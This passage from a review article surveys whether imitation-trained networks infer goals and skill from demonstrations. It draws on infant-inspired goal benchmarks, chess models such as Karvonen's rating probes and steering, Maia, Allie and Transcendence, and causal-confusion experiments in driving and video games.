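Gandhi and colleagues adapted experiments on infants to create situations in which a shortcut and the goal lead to different actions. A network receives eight short animations of a simple shape moving around a grid. In one task, the shape always goes to the same one of two objects, which stays in roughly the same place. The objects then swap positions. In one ending the shape goes to its usual object in the new place, and in the other it goes to its usual place, where the other object now is. The network passes if its largest prediction error is greater for the second ending, so guessing scores 50%.

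Gandhi and colleagues trained two behaviour-cloning networks on simpler episodes. One averaged over the frames of each animation, and the other was a recurrent network that read them in order. When the objects were swapped, the averaging network scored 26.3%, because it had learned where the shape usually went rather than which object it usually chose. The recurrent network scored 48.3%. Like a third network that predicted video frames, it tended to predict that the shape would go to the nearer object, regardless of the shape's earlier choices. Both behaviour-cloning networks scored above 90% on a test of whether the shape would take a short route to an object, so they had learned how agents move towards objects but not which object a particular agent wanted.

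This is clear evidence that low training loss doesn't guarantee goal inference, but the networks also faced a large distribution shift. In the training episodes about preferences, both objects were right next to the shape, so it hardly had to move. *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines* (Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues, 2023) reports that the recurrent clone did about ten times worse than the other network on those episodes even before the shift, so it may never have learned about preferences.

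Stojnić and colleagues also showed the animations to 11-month-old infants over Zoom. They measured how long the infants looked at each ending, since infants tend to look longer at events that surprise them. In the main experiment, each of the six tasks had results from 47 to 49 infants. The infants looked longer at the unexpected ending in two tasks, one where the shape went to the other object after the swap and one where a previously efficient shape took a needless detour. In the other four tasks, the difference was too small to be reliable.

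None of the networks closely matched the infants. On a standardised scale, the networks' typical distance from the infants' results was between 0.30 and 0.49. A dummy model that responded identically to both endings was closer, at 0.14, but this comparison favours the dummy because the infants' responses to the two endings differed only slightly.

Later systems did better on some tasks. Hein and Diepold (2022), in *Comparing Intuitions about Agents’ Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants*, used a video transformer. Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling (2024), in *Neural Reasoning about Agents’ Goals, Preferences, and Actions*, introduced IRENE, which predicts the shape's next position from a graph of the objects and their spatial relations. Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues (2022), in *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind*, built a model by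 hand that infers each agent's preferences and its $\beta$, using the rule of noisy rationality. These are the scores in per cent on the tasks that bear most closely on goals, alternatives and skill:

| What the task tests | Averaging clone | Recurrent clone | Video transformer | IRENE | Bayesian model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether an agent keeps to its preferred object | 26.3 | 48.3 | 80.8 | 48.5 | 99.7 |
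| Whether a preference belongs to one agent only | 48.7 | 48.2 | 49.2 | 74.9 | 99.2 |
| What an agent does when its preferred object is out of reach | 76.9 | 81.6 | 85.5 | 85.8 | 99.7 |
| Whether an agent that was inefficient before may be so again | 73.8 | 56.5 | 34.1 | 85.7 | 96.6 |

The Bayesian model shows that inferring goals and skill is enough to solve these tasks. But it received the exact positions of all the objects, and its designers supplied the rules of the world and the theory of how agents choose. Bortoletto and colleagues also object that the designers tuned its scoring on artificial data similar to the test.

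None of the systems that learned from data did well on both preferences and skill. Of the later systems, IRENE is the closest to behaviour cloning. Bortoletto and colleagues conclude that it can tie preferences to particular agents, but this conclusion is hard to reconcile with its chance-level score on whether an agent keeps to its preferred object. A simplified version of IRENE, given only the relations between neighbouring objects, scored 98.2% on tying preferences to agents but 31.7% on expecting short routes. Evidently, a network can pass one of these tasks for reasons that have little to do with understanding the agent.

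### Small worlds and built-in goals

The demonstrators in these experiments had few goals to choose from: four pairs of colours, two arm movements or 24 places. With so few goals, a network can learn a separate routine for each and then only has to identify which one is running. Kobayashi and colleagues' final task put familiar subgoals in a new order but added no new ones, and Doering and colleagues' network can't represent a destination outside its fixed list. People often want things that nobody in the training data wanted, and a predictor would need a more general idea of goals to anticipate them.

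The researchers also wrote most of the programs to choose a goal first and then find a way to reach it, so goals describe the programs' behaviour exactly. Human behaviour may not be so simple. A driver may take the usual road out of habit, change destination halfway, or want both a quick journey and a pleasant one. Doering and colleagues acknowledge that if behaviour doesn't come from beliefs and desires in the way they assume, the quantities their network estimates are not well defined. A useful control would be to train the same networks on programs that follow fixed habits and see whether the probes still appear to find goals.

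Skill received much less attention than goals. Kobayashi and colleagues made their demonstrator less reliable by replacing some of its moves with random ones, and the matrices could still control the network. But they used the same error rate throughout each set of recordings, so the network never had to distinguish a good demonstrator from a bad one. The Baby Intuitions Benchmark requires that distinction, but only between efficient and inefficient agents. Researchers need demonstrators at many skill levels, all pursuing the same goal, to test whether a predictor learns a scale of ability.

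## Chess records: what models of human games learn about player skill

Rated chess games, unlike the artificial experiments, provide demonstrators at many skill levels, nearly all of whom are trying to win. Lichess, a free chess website, publishes its players' games with both players' ratings, so researchers can train on millions of them. The rules determine which moves are available at every turn, and a chess engine, a program that plays far better than any person, can score each one. Because the goal hardly varies, these records can show a good deal about whether policies learn skill, but little about whether they infer goals.

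Most chess ratings follow the Elo system or a close relative of it. As *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) explains, a rating is relative to those of other players and comes from comparing actual results with expected ones. If a win counts as 1 and a draw as half, a player rated $R_A$ should score on average

$$E=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

per game against an opponent rated $R_B$. A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of 76%, and a lead of 500 points gives 95%. Magnus Carlsen, the strongest human player, had a rating of 2831 in 2025, and the engine Stockfish has an estimated 3642. Online ratings tend to run higher than official ones, so figures from different studies are only roughly comparable.

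### A network that never sees the ratings

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two networks on 16 million Lichess games. The networks learned to predict the next character in written move records, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", without being given a picture of the board, the rules or the players' ratings. The larger network, with 16 layers and 50 million parameters, made legal moves 99.8% of the time and scored 64% against the weakest level of Stockfish, which plays at a rating of about 1300. In a sample of 100 games, every one had departed from the training data by the tenth turn, so the network wasn't just reproducing memorised games.

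Karvonen then fitted a linear probe to the network's activations between turns 25 and 35 to test whether they encoded White's rating. The probe distinguished players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy. A probe on the same network with random weights was 69.3% accurate.

The untrained network scores so high because random weights scramble the input without destroying all the information in it. Game records of strong and weak players differ, perhaps in how often the players castle or capture, and a probe can learn to use any differences that remain after the scrambling. Unequal numbers of strong and weak players would also raise the score. The fair measure of what training added is therefore the drop in the error rate from 30.7% to 9.5%, which is still large.

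The task was also easy because it excluded players rated between 1550 and 2050. When Karvonen used a probe to estimate exact ratings, its average error was 150 points, compared with 215 for the untrained network. Most of the games came from players rated between 1550 and 1900, a range so narrow that even a crude guess would have a fairly small error. The network evidently represents something that distinguishes a club expert from a casual player, but the evidence that it distinguishes smaller differences in skill is much weaker.

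Caution is also warranted because simple habits reveal something about a player's rating. *Predicting Human Chess Moves* (2025) used n-gram models, which only count short runs of moves, to assign players to one of seven skill groups. From the first 16 half-moves (eight by each player), the models picked the right group up to 31.7% of the time, compared with about 14% for random guessing. Such counts don't reflect what makes a move good, and a probe that predicts ratings might likewise rely on which openings a player prefers.

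### Turning the skill up and down

Karvonen's interventions are better evidence that the network represents playing strength. Karvonen averaged the network's activations over 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak ones, then subtracted the weak players' average from the strong players' to get a direction $v$ in activation space. Adding a multiple of $v$ to the activations, $x\leftarrow x+\alpha v$, should make the network predict stronger moves, and subtracting it should have the opposite effect.

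The networks then played 5,000 games against the weakest level of Stockfish in each condition. Some games began from the normal starting position and others after 20 random moves. These are the percentage scores, with a draw counting as half a win:

| Network and start | Unchanged | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal start | 69.6 | 72.3 | 11.9 |
| 8 layers, normal start | 49.6 | 54.8 | 5.5 |
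| 16 layers, random start | 16.7 | 43.2 | 5.9 |
| 8 layers, random start | 15.7 | 31.3 | 3.6 |

By the Elo formula, adding the direction raised the larger network's rating by about 23 points in games with a normal start and about 230 in games with a random start. Subtracting the direction lowered the rating by about 490 points in games with a normal start.

The drop in performance is less informative than the improvement after random openings, because almost any damage to a network makes it play worse. Karvonen limited the damage by choosing changes that left at least 98% of moves legal, but a change of the same size in a random direction would be a useful control. The improvement is much harder to explain as damage, and the larger network could evidently play those positions far better than it did by default.

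Karvonen suggests that the network treated the random moves as a sign of weak players and so predicted more weak moves. In support of this, the skill probe classified 99.4% of 4,000 games with random openings as low skill. Twenty senseless moves are far more probable from a beginner than from an expert, so the averaging formula shifts weight to beginners, and the best prediction of the next move is a beginner's move. That prediction is correct for human players, but a random-number generator chose these moves, so they contained no information about how well the network ought to play. The mistake resembles a clone's self-delusion about its own actions.

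An alternative explanation is distribution shift. Random openings produce positions unlike any in the training data, and both the network and the probe may work badly there. A probe fitted to ordinary games must still classify these games as high or low skill, and it may classify them as low for reasons unrelated to skill. Distribution shift probably accounts for some of the loss, because even with the added direction the network scored 43.2% rather than 69.6%. However, it doesn't explain why a direction taken from ordinary games by strong and weak players recovers so much. The probe's own direction worked nearly as well, raising the score after random openings to 42.2%. The probe therefore reads something close to what the network uses, which probe experiments often fail to show.

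### How much the history helps once the rating is known

Karvonen didn't measure how much inferring a player's skill lowers the prediction loss. The nearest evidence comes from *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026), which trained small networks to predict the next move from the current position, both players' ratings and a varying number of past positions. The network's top choice matched the human move 54.0% of the time with no past positions, and 55.4% of the time with either seven or 31. The gain was largest for weak players.

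Monroe and colleagues think that the history probably helps by providing information about the player. If it revealed a lasting trait, such as style, then 31 positions should help more than seven, which contain only three of the player's own moves. Longer records do contain such traits, since individual players are recognisable from a few of their games. But the benefit levels off quickly, which fits better with something short-lived, such as the player's current plan or a threat that the opponent has just made and a weak player is likely to miss. We would also not expect the history to reveal much about skill here, because the network already had the rating.

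A simple experiment is missing, in which two networks would receive full game records but only one would also receive the players' ratings. The difference in their log-loss at each turn would show how much information about skill the game so far had not supplied. If the network without ratings is learning to infer skill, that difference should shrink as the game goes on.

### Maia: giving the policy the rating

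The Maia models receive the player's rating as an input, so they don't need to infer skill. They show how a policy uses a player's skill level when it is given, but not whether a policy works out that level itself.

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first version of Maia, a set of nine networks, each trained on players in one rating band from 1100 to 1900. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced them with a single network that takes one of 11 rating categories as an input. Maia-3, the latest version, by Monroe and colleagues, has a built-in scale of ability. It represents a rating as a point on the line between two learned vectors, one for the weakest possible player and one for the strongest. On a standard set of 884,049 positions, the original Maia matches 51.6% of human moves, Maia-2 matches 52.0% and Maia-3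 matches 57.1%. *UniMaia* (2026), which takes ratings as part of a written description of the game, is generally more accurate for stronger players, whose moves are more consistent.

When Maia-2 receives a low rating, it blunders in positions where it would find the best move at a high rating. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) asked whether the low rating removes knowledge from the network or changes how the network uses it. They collected more than a million such positions and fitted probes for 172 chess concepts, such as whether a particular piece is under threat, at each of the 11 rating categories.

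The probes were about 96% accurate at every rating, and the accuracy for a typical concept varied by only 0.57 percentage points between ratings. Probes fitted at one rating also worked at the others. So the network still encodes that the player's queen is under attack when it predicts a move that loses the queen.

Jiao, Eilender and colleagues next retrained only the final layer, which turns the network's activations into move probabilities, using a separate version for each of 71 concepts. For ratings below 1200, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. It still reached 80.0% when the new layers were trained only on activations produced at the highest rating. In a separate test, amplifying internal features associated with a concept raised the share from 14.4% to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% for random features.

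These results only loosely resemble the rule of noisy rationality, in which an expert and a novice share the same values $Q$ and differ only in $\beta$. The 172 concepts describe the current position, whereas $Q$ depends on what each move leads to. The new final layers were also specialised. From a rating of 1200 upwards, a layer trained for one concept did worse on average than the original layer in positions where another concept was decisive. If the network stored one strong player's judgement and an adjustable noise level, a single correction should have worked in every position.

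The study's findings apply to the network, not to weak players, who may lose the queen because they never noticed the attack. Similarly, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues argue that matching a novice's behaviour doesn't show that a simulated student has a novice's knowledge.

*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) examines where in the network the rating has its effect. Attention heads are the parts of the network that combine information from different squares. Litman removed each of the 128 heads in an eight-layer version of Maia-3 in turn and measured how much each removal changed the score of a chosen move. Weighting each layer by these changes gives the average depth at which the network computes the move.

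The test moves were forks, in which one piece attacks the king and queen at once. As the rating input rose from 700 to 2500, the average depth increased by 0.88 layers for knight forks and by 0.52 to 0.55 layers for forks by pawns, bishops and rooks. One early head contributed about the same amount at every rating, while two later heads that seem to deal with knight moves contributed four to eight times as much at the highest rating as at the lowest.

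Litman notes a parallel with human players, who plan further ahead as they become more expert. The parallel may be superficial, because depth in a network is not the same as the number of moves considered. Litman's results are evidence against equating the two, since the shift was about as large for checkmates in one move as for checkmates in three. It also occurred for blunders, although the network assigned them lower probabilities as the rating rose. The rating reorganises the computation instead of just adding noise at the end, but Litman leaves open what the later heads compute.

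### Playing better than everyone in the training data

A policy that copies its demonstrators perfectly should play about as well as they do. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) examines when a policy trained by imitation can outplay the best of its demonstrators.

If the players contribute equally to the data in every position, the clone with the lowest log-loss follows the plain average of their policies. If each move also has a value, the expected value of the clone's move is the average of the players' expected values. That average can't exceed the highest of those values, so the clone can't beat the best player.

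The result changes if the clone favours its most probable moves. The usual way to do this is to lower the temperature $\tau$, which replaces each probability $p(a)$ with

$$p_\tau(a)=\frac{p(a)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{a'}p(a')^{1/\tau}}.$$

A sampling temperature of 1 leaves the clone's move probabilities unchanged, and as the temperature approaches zero, the clone nearly always plays its most probable move.

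If three players each find the best move half the time and each make a different mistake the rest of the time, their average policy gives the best move a probability of 50% and each mistake 16.7%. A clone that samples from this policy is right half the time, just like the players. At a temperature of 0.5 it is right 75% of the time, and near zero it is almost always right. Like a majority vote, a low temperature favours the move the players agree on over their separate mistakes. If all three made the same mistake 60% of the time, a clone with a temperature near zero would make that mistake almost every time.

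Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained networks of 50 million parameters on Lichess games, limiting each network's data to players below a maximum rating. The data included the moves and result of each game but no ratings. The networks then played 100 games against Stockfish at each of three levels. At a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outperform the players it was trained on.

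Most of the improvement came from a few important positions. In games played by the 1000-rated network, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, but by more than five points in some positions. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6% to 29.6%. A weak player may play sensibly for most of a game and lose it with one blunder. Lowering the temperature acts as a vote among players, which removes blunders that the others wouldn't make.

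Zhang, Zhu and colleagues attribute the failure of the 1500 network to a lack of diversity. In positions common enough to compare, moves varied most among players rated up to 1000, less among those up to 1300, and least among those up to 1500. When players mostly choose the same move, a vote over their choices corrects fewer mistakes. The network's size may also have limited it. Karvonen's larger network had the same number of parameters and trained on games with an average rating of 1690, yet its 64% score against a 1300-level opponent corresponds to a rating of only about 1400. The comparison is rough because the two studies measured ratings differently, but it suggests that a network of this size that isn't shown the board may not get much beyond 1500 on any human data.

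None of this requires the network to infer who is playing. In the example with three players, the clone only needs to know how often each move is played in that position. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues also prove that a clone can outperform a single demonstrator who plays the best move most of the time and a random one otherwise, and in that case there are no different players to distinguish. Their networks may well have estimated skill, as Karvonen's did, but playing above the level of the training data isn't evidence that they did.

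The result also gives little support to Sutskever's suggestion about predicting much more capable people, because the vote only removes errors from the data. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues say they found no evidence that the network produced solutions a human expert could not.

### When it matters who is playing

Their proof assumes that every player is equally likely to have produced the data for a given position. They note that if some players were more likely than others, Bayes' rule would give those players more weight, and a clone might then beat its best demonstrator without lowering the temperature. They left this case to future work.

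Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, took it up. Let $r_A(s)$ and $r_B(s)$ be how well two players do in position $s$, and let $g_A(s)$ and $g_B(s)$ be the probabilities that a recording of that position came from each of them. For the clone to outperform both players, it is necessary that

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r_A-r_B)(g_A-g_B)\big]>0.$$

Each player must tend to appear more often where that player is stronger. The reason is visible in the clone's average performance, $g_Ar_A+g_Br_B$, which equals

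$$\tfrac12(r_A+r_B)+\tfrac12(r_A-r_B)(g_A-g_B).$$

The first part is the ordinary average of the two players, so any advantage must come from the second. The condition isn't sufficient, because the model can beat the better player only if the expectation exceeds the difference between the two players' average performances.

Suppose Anna finds the right move in 90% of attacking positions and 50% of endgames, and Boris does the reverse. Over an equal mix of positions, each is right 70% of the time. If 80% of the recorded attacks are Anna's and 80% of the recorded endgames are Boris's, a clone that samples at a temperature of 1 is right 82% of the time. It follows the averaging formula, which gives Anna more weight in attacks and Boris more weight in endgames.

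The clone could still reach 82% without representing either player. It needs only to learn how often people play each move in an attack, and those frequencies favour good moves because Anna supplied most of the examples. To test whether the clone represents the player, an experiment would have to give it the same position with two different histories, one typical of Anna and one typical of Boris, and check whether its predictions change.

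Abreu and colleagues tested their theory on text about invented facts, which let them control what each author believed. With 100 authors who each knew only 20% of the facts and made independent mistakes about the rest, a small language model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of zero, but stayed close to its authors' accuracy at a temperature of 1. When the authors had specialities, the model did well only if there were enough authors and they wrote mostly about what they knew.

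Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mixture of Masters* that a single network trained on the games of thousands of strong chess players blurs their styles together and suppresses rare but effective ideas. Their system has several small networks, each trained to imitate one grandmaster, and another network that chooses between them at every move. It did better against Stockfish than the individual imitators and ordinary networks trained on the pooled games. However, the designers separated the players themselves by sorting the games before training. ILEED, a method that estimates each demonstrator's skill from the data, has also been tested on chess endgames.

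### Why clones of strong players fall short

Majority voting helps clones of weak players but seems to help clones of strong players much less. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021), Jacob, Wu and colleagues compared the original Maia models with the players they imitate. At low temperature, the weakest Maia appears to play better than the players it was trained on. The strongest, trained on players rated 1900 to 1999, is hundreds of rating points weaker than those players except in the fastest games, where people have little time to plan.

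Jacob and colleagues suspected that the clones lacked planning, so they added a search. Starting from the current position, the program repeatedly explores possible continuations. At each step it follows the move with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a)+c\,\pi(a\mid s)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{N(s,a)+1}.$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is how well the move $a$ has turned out in the exploration so far, as estimated by a network trained to predict results. $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the program has tried the move, and $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the clone's probability that a person would play it. The constant $c$ determines how closely the search follows the clone. After 50 explorations, the program predicts the move it has tried most.

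The search made the predictions of human moves more accurate as well as improving the play. The table gives the percentage of moves predicted correctly, where a smaller $c$ means that the search has more influence:

| Players | Clone alone | $c=5$ | $c=2$ | $c=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated 1100 | 51.1 | 51.3 | 50.8 | 49.5 |
| Rated 1500 | 52.4 | 52.9 | 52.8 | 51.9 |
| Rated 1900 | 53.2 | 54.0 | 54.3 | 53.8 |

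With some values of $c$, the program beat the plain clone in more than 90% of games and still predicted human moves better than the clone did. Adjusting the search's probabilities improved the log-loss as well.

This is some of the best evidence that comparing alternatives lowers the prediction loss. Both the benefit and the optimal influence of the search rise with the player's rating, as we would expect if strong players look further ahead and respond to smaller differences between moves. The result also shows that these particular clones hadn't learned to do all of this planning on their own, although it would have lowered their loss. Krueger's argument that a flexible imitator should learn an approximate planner may still hold for larger networks, but the training objective did not guarantee such a planner here.

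A much larger test used human opponents. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, trained a network called Allie on 91 million Lichess games, with both ratings supplied at the start of each. It also learned to predict how long a person would think about each move. In one version, the amount of search was proportional to that predicted time. Several versions of Allie and the original Maia then played 7,483 games against 2,412 people, with most versions set to match the opponent's rating. The table shows the rating at which each system performed, along with its accuracy in predicting human moves:

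| System | Against players rated 1100 | Against players rated 2500 | Moves predicted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia | 1251 | 2138 | 51.6 |
| Allie without search | 1134 | 2136 | 55.7 |
| Allie with variable search | 1196 | 2528 | 55.9 |

Without search, Allie was a good match for players below about 2100 but played some 360 points too weakly against the strongest. Giving the network a rating of 2500 was not enough to make it play at that level, even at zero temperature, where it always chose its most probable move. That version performed at only 2260 against 2500-rated players.

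The search added nearly 400 points against those players but raised overall prediction accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. This is partly because the accuracy figure covers players of all ratings, and search improved prediction mainly above 2300. Rare errors also affect the result of a game much more than they affect the average prediction score. Allie's results show that prediction accuracy is a poor guide to whether a policy has acquired its demonstrator's skill, as did the KlaskTron clones, which predicted their expert better without playing better.

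Later results suggest that better networks can close some of the prediction gap without search. Monroe and colleagues found that enlarging their networks improved prediction several times as much for strong players as for weak ones. For very strong players, Maia-3 was up to five percentage points more accurate than earlier systems without search, and it also outperformed Allie with search. For weak and intermediate players, accuracy seems to level off at around 50% because their play is simple but inconsistent. Prediction accuracy alone can't show whether Maia-3 plays at the level of a 2500-rated opponent. Testing that would require games against people, like those Allie played.

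### Learned look-ahead

A network could predict strong players' moves better by doing some of the search internally. Jenner and colleagues had earlier found signs of internal search in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) extended the tests to longer sequences of moves. Cruz studied the part of the engine that proposes moves after a single pass through the network, without outside search.

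The experiments used puzzles with one winning sequence. Cruz ran the network on each puzzle and on a slightly altered version in which the winning first move no longer worked. Copying activations from the altered run into the original run, one square at a time, showed which squares the network relied on. In many puzzles, its first move depended on the squares where its next two moves would land (the third and fifth moves of the sequence, counting the opponent's replies). Some evidence extended to the seventh move, though a probe could identify that square with only low accuracy.

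Cruz also used 609 puzzles that had more than one promising line of play. Altering the activations on squares that belonged to one line often made the network switch to the other. This suggests that the network considers alternatives rather than following a single memorised sequence. But the effects varied greatly between types of puzzle. Copying activations showed no clear direct effect for the opponent's replies, although probes could find information about them.

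Leela learned from games against itself, so these results aren't directly about cloning people, but its training is close to behaviour cloning. Monroe and colleagues describe how its network learns to predict the moves chosen by a search program, which compares possible continuations. The network's learned look-ahead is therefore good evidence that learning to predict a planner can produce some planning. Human players are noisier demonstrators than the search program, and most of them plan less. Cruz's tests on Maia-3, which use the same positions at ratings of 700 and 2500, could show whether a clone of people also looks ahead, and whether it looks further ahead when predicting a stronger player.

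## Video games and driving: predicting actions by shortcut

Unlike a chess player, who makes a new decision on every move, a driver mostly keeps doing what they were doing a fraction of a second ago. A recording with many frames a second therefore contains long runs of the same action, and a policy can predict most of them without having learned why the driver acted. This is why the best practical evidence against the claim that a policy must understand people to predict them comes from driving and video games, where clones have predicted people's actions well from the wrong cues.

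### The brake light and the previous action

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example, in which two policies are cloned from the same driver. One sees the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The other sees the same images with the dashboard blacked out. Drivers usually keep braking for many images in a row, so the first clone learns to brake when the light is on. Both clones have a low training loss, but only the second drives well, because it had to learn to brake for pedestrians. The error of mistaking something that merely accompanies an action for its cause is now usually called causal confusion.

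To produce the effect on purpose, de Haan and colleagues printed the previous action as a small number in the corner of the screen in several Atari games. In Pong, the clone that could see the number predicted new demonstrations better than the clone that couldn't, but it scored worse when it played. They also cite Wang and colleagues' experiment in a realistic driving game. A clone that received the car's past positions had a lower prediction error than one that didn't (0.83 against 0.99), but it drove only 54% as far and had nearly twice as many collisions. The collision counts varied a lot between runs, but the experiment is still a practical case where a longer history lowered the loss without making the policy any better at what the driver was trying to do.

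Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, traced many such failures to policies that repeat the previous action. A policy can infer the driver's last action from two consecutive images, and predicting the same action again is nearly always right. At a red light, this prediction is wrong only when the driver sets off.

The training pressure to learn about a traffic light can be weak. As a rough example, suppose a car waits for 30 seconds and the camera takes 20 images a second, so the action changes once in 600 steps. A policy that ignores the light and gives a probability of 599/600 to repeating the last action has an average log-loss of 0.012 nats, so using the light can reduce the loss by at most that much. With one image a second, it could reduce the loss by up to 0.146 nats per step. When driving, the policy that ignores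 the light never sets off if it always takes its most probable action. If it samples its actions, it sets off at a random moment, whether the light is red or green.

Wen and colleagues tested for copying in six simulated control tasks, such as making a two-legged figure walk. They trained a small network to predict each action from the previous nine, once on the expert's actions and once on those of a clone that saw two observations at a time. The clone's actions were easier to predict in all six tasks, with an error about a third of the expert's for a running "half-cheetah" and about a fortieth for a humanoid. Some of this extra predictability may be harmless, since a clone can smooth out an expert's random corrections, as the flight-simulator autopilots did. But the clones whose actions were most predictable relative to the expert's tended to perform worst, and some half-cheetahs never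 started moving.

Overfitting doesn't explain these results, because the clones given more history also predicted new demonstrations better. A person's previous action is good evidence of what they will do next. When the policy is acting, the previous action is its own and is no longer good evidence, so copying it is related to self-delusion.

Both groups proposed remedies. De Haan and colleagues trained one network to work with any subset of its inputs, then found the right subset by asking the expert or testing the policies. Wen and colleagues trained their policy to discard information in its inputs about the previous action unless it also helped predict the next one. The second method needs only recordings, but its designers must know in advance which shortcut to remove.

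### Does more data cure it?

The early experiments used small networks and little data. Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026) ran the largest recent test, reported in *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*. They collected more than 8,300 hours of gameplay from experienced players, recorded at 20 frames per second, in over 40 video games, including Doom, Quake and Need for Speed. They trained policies with 150 million, 300 million, 600 million and 1.2 billion parameters to predict the players' keyboard and mouse actions.

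These policies receive the player's past actions directly, which makes copying them easy. Yue and colleagues kept this input because policies without it changed their actions too often, whereas people hold keys down. They saw a lot of copying when they had little data and the main network predicted every key and mouse movement. Copying was much less of a problem when they used more data and added a small separate network, the action decoder, to turn the main network's output into individual keys and movements.

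They first studied the problem in a toy version of the braking example. The policy sees whether there is an obstacle, whether the brake light is on from the previous step, and three random numbers. The demonstrator brakes exactly when there is an obstacle. Obstacles stay for several steps, so the light is a good predictor but not a perfect one. The score for having learned the right rule is

$$c=\log p(\text{brake}\mid\text{obstacle, no light})-\log p(\text{brake}\mid\text{no obstacle, light}).$$

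The measure is negative for a policy that follows the light and grows without limit as a policy comes to follow only the obstacle. Every network with at least one non-linear layer learned approximately the right rule, and deeper ones learned it faster. A linear network made no progress, although it can represent the rule.

The linear result is odd. If Yue and colleagues trained this network on the log-loss, it is ordinary logistic regression, whose loss has no false minimum, so a long enough run should find the rule. The result probably reflects the speed of learning under their settings more than what a linear policy can learn. The toy task also favours the claim about understanding, because the light predicts the wrong action whenever an obstacle appears or disappears, and a policy has to stop relying on it to reach the lowest loss.

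For the full-sized policies, they trained each size on between 6% and 100% of a set of about 500 million images. The loss of the largest policy fell with the number of images $D$ according to

$$L(D)=1.111+\left(\frac{17}{D}\right)^{0.2336}.$$

This loss is the perplexity of the keyboard predictions, the exponential of the log-loss. By this formula, going from 30 million images to 500 million lowers the perplexity from 1.146 to 1.129, or by about 0.015 nats of log-loss. Most keyboard actions are evidently easy to predict, so any improvement in the policy's reasons for acting would affect only a very small part of the average.

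### What the image score measures

Nobody can list the true causes of every action in 40 games, so Yue and colleagues measured how much each policy relied on the screen. They replaced about half of the images in a recording with images from other scenes of the same game and left the past actions unchanged. The score adds up how much the policy's predictions changed:

$$\text{score}=\sum D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(o,a)\,\|\,f(\tilde o,a)\big).$$

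Here $f$ is the policy, $a$ the past actions, $o$ the original images and $\tilde o$ the altered ones. A policy that only copied past actions would score zero. For the version of each policy with the lowest test loss, the score rose with the size of the policy and the amount of data. But with the smallest data set, of 30 million images, larger policies didn't reliably score higher.

This is good evidence that scale reduces the copying of past actions from the action input, but not that the policies have learned what the player is trying to do. A policy would score well whether it braked for a pedestrian or for the dashboard light, because the light is part of the image. Game screens contain many similar cues, such as the flash of a gun the player has just fired.

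The score also kept rising after a policy began to overfit. At some points in training, the 600-million-parameter policy scored higher with 30 million images than with 500 million, presumably because a policy that memorises particular images depends heavily on them. Yue and colleagues therefore advise reading the score together with the test loss.

They also found that a policy can depend on an image in ways that a player doesn't. Early policies predicted the actions in recordings well but played badly, partly because the recordings were compressed video and the live game was not. Shrinking the image in two different ways also led to different outputs, even though the results looked identical to people. They fixed the mismatch in shrinking and reduced the rest by randomly distorting the training images.

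Larger policies played somewhat better. Average lap times in a simple hovercraft race fell from 41.1 seconds for the smallest policy to 36.8 for the largest, and human judges who didn't know which policy they were watching preferred the larger ones. But, as with the KlaskTron clones, a lower loss didn't always lead to better play. Yue and colleagues trained a 600-million-parameter policy first on about ten times as much unlabelled video, using another network to guess the players' actions. Its test loss was substantially lower than that of the ordinary policy of the same size, but the judges showed no significant preference for it.

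### The maze with three buttons

A maze in Quake tests more directly whether the policies pick up a player's aim. The player has to press three red buttons on the walls to open a door. On the project's website, Yue and colleagues report that their policy pressed all three in about 20% of trials. When they gave it the written instruction "press the red button", it did so in about 80%.

They ran each policy five times with the instruction and five times without, so these figures probably represent four successes with it and one without. A gap at least that large in the same direction would arise by chance about one time in ten. But the instruction helped policies of all four sizes, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

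According to the website, the buttons are hard to learn because many players press one while turning round, so a recording with a press looks almost the same as one without. Log-loss weights every step equally, however much the player cares about it, so a policy that misses the press scores almost as well as one that predicts it, even though it then can't leave the maze.

The policy could evidently press the buttons, since a few words were enough to make it do so. Karvonen's chess network could similarly play positions after random openings much better than it did by default. In the maze, though, the policy lacked a goal, and the experimenters supplied one. They had also supplied goals during training, using a commercial video model that processed the recordings and generated instructions that might have guided the player, such as "move toward the skull gate". Another system had therefore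 already done much of the goal inference, and the policy learned to connect that system's written guesses with actions. Yue and colleagues say that the policy can follow only simple instructions like those in its training data.

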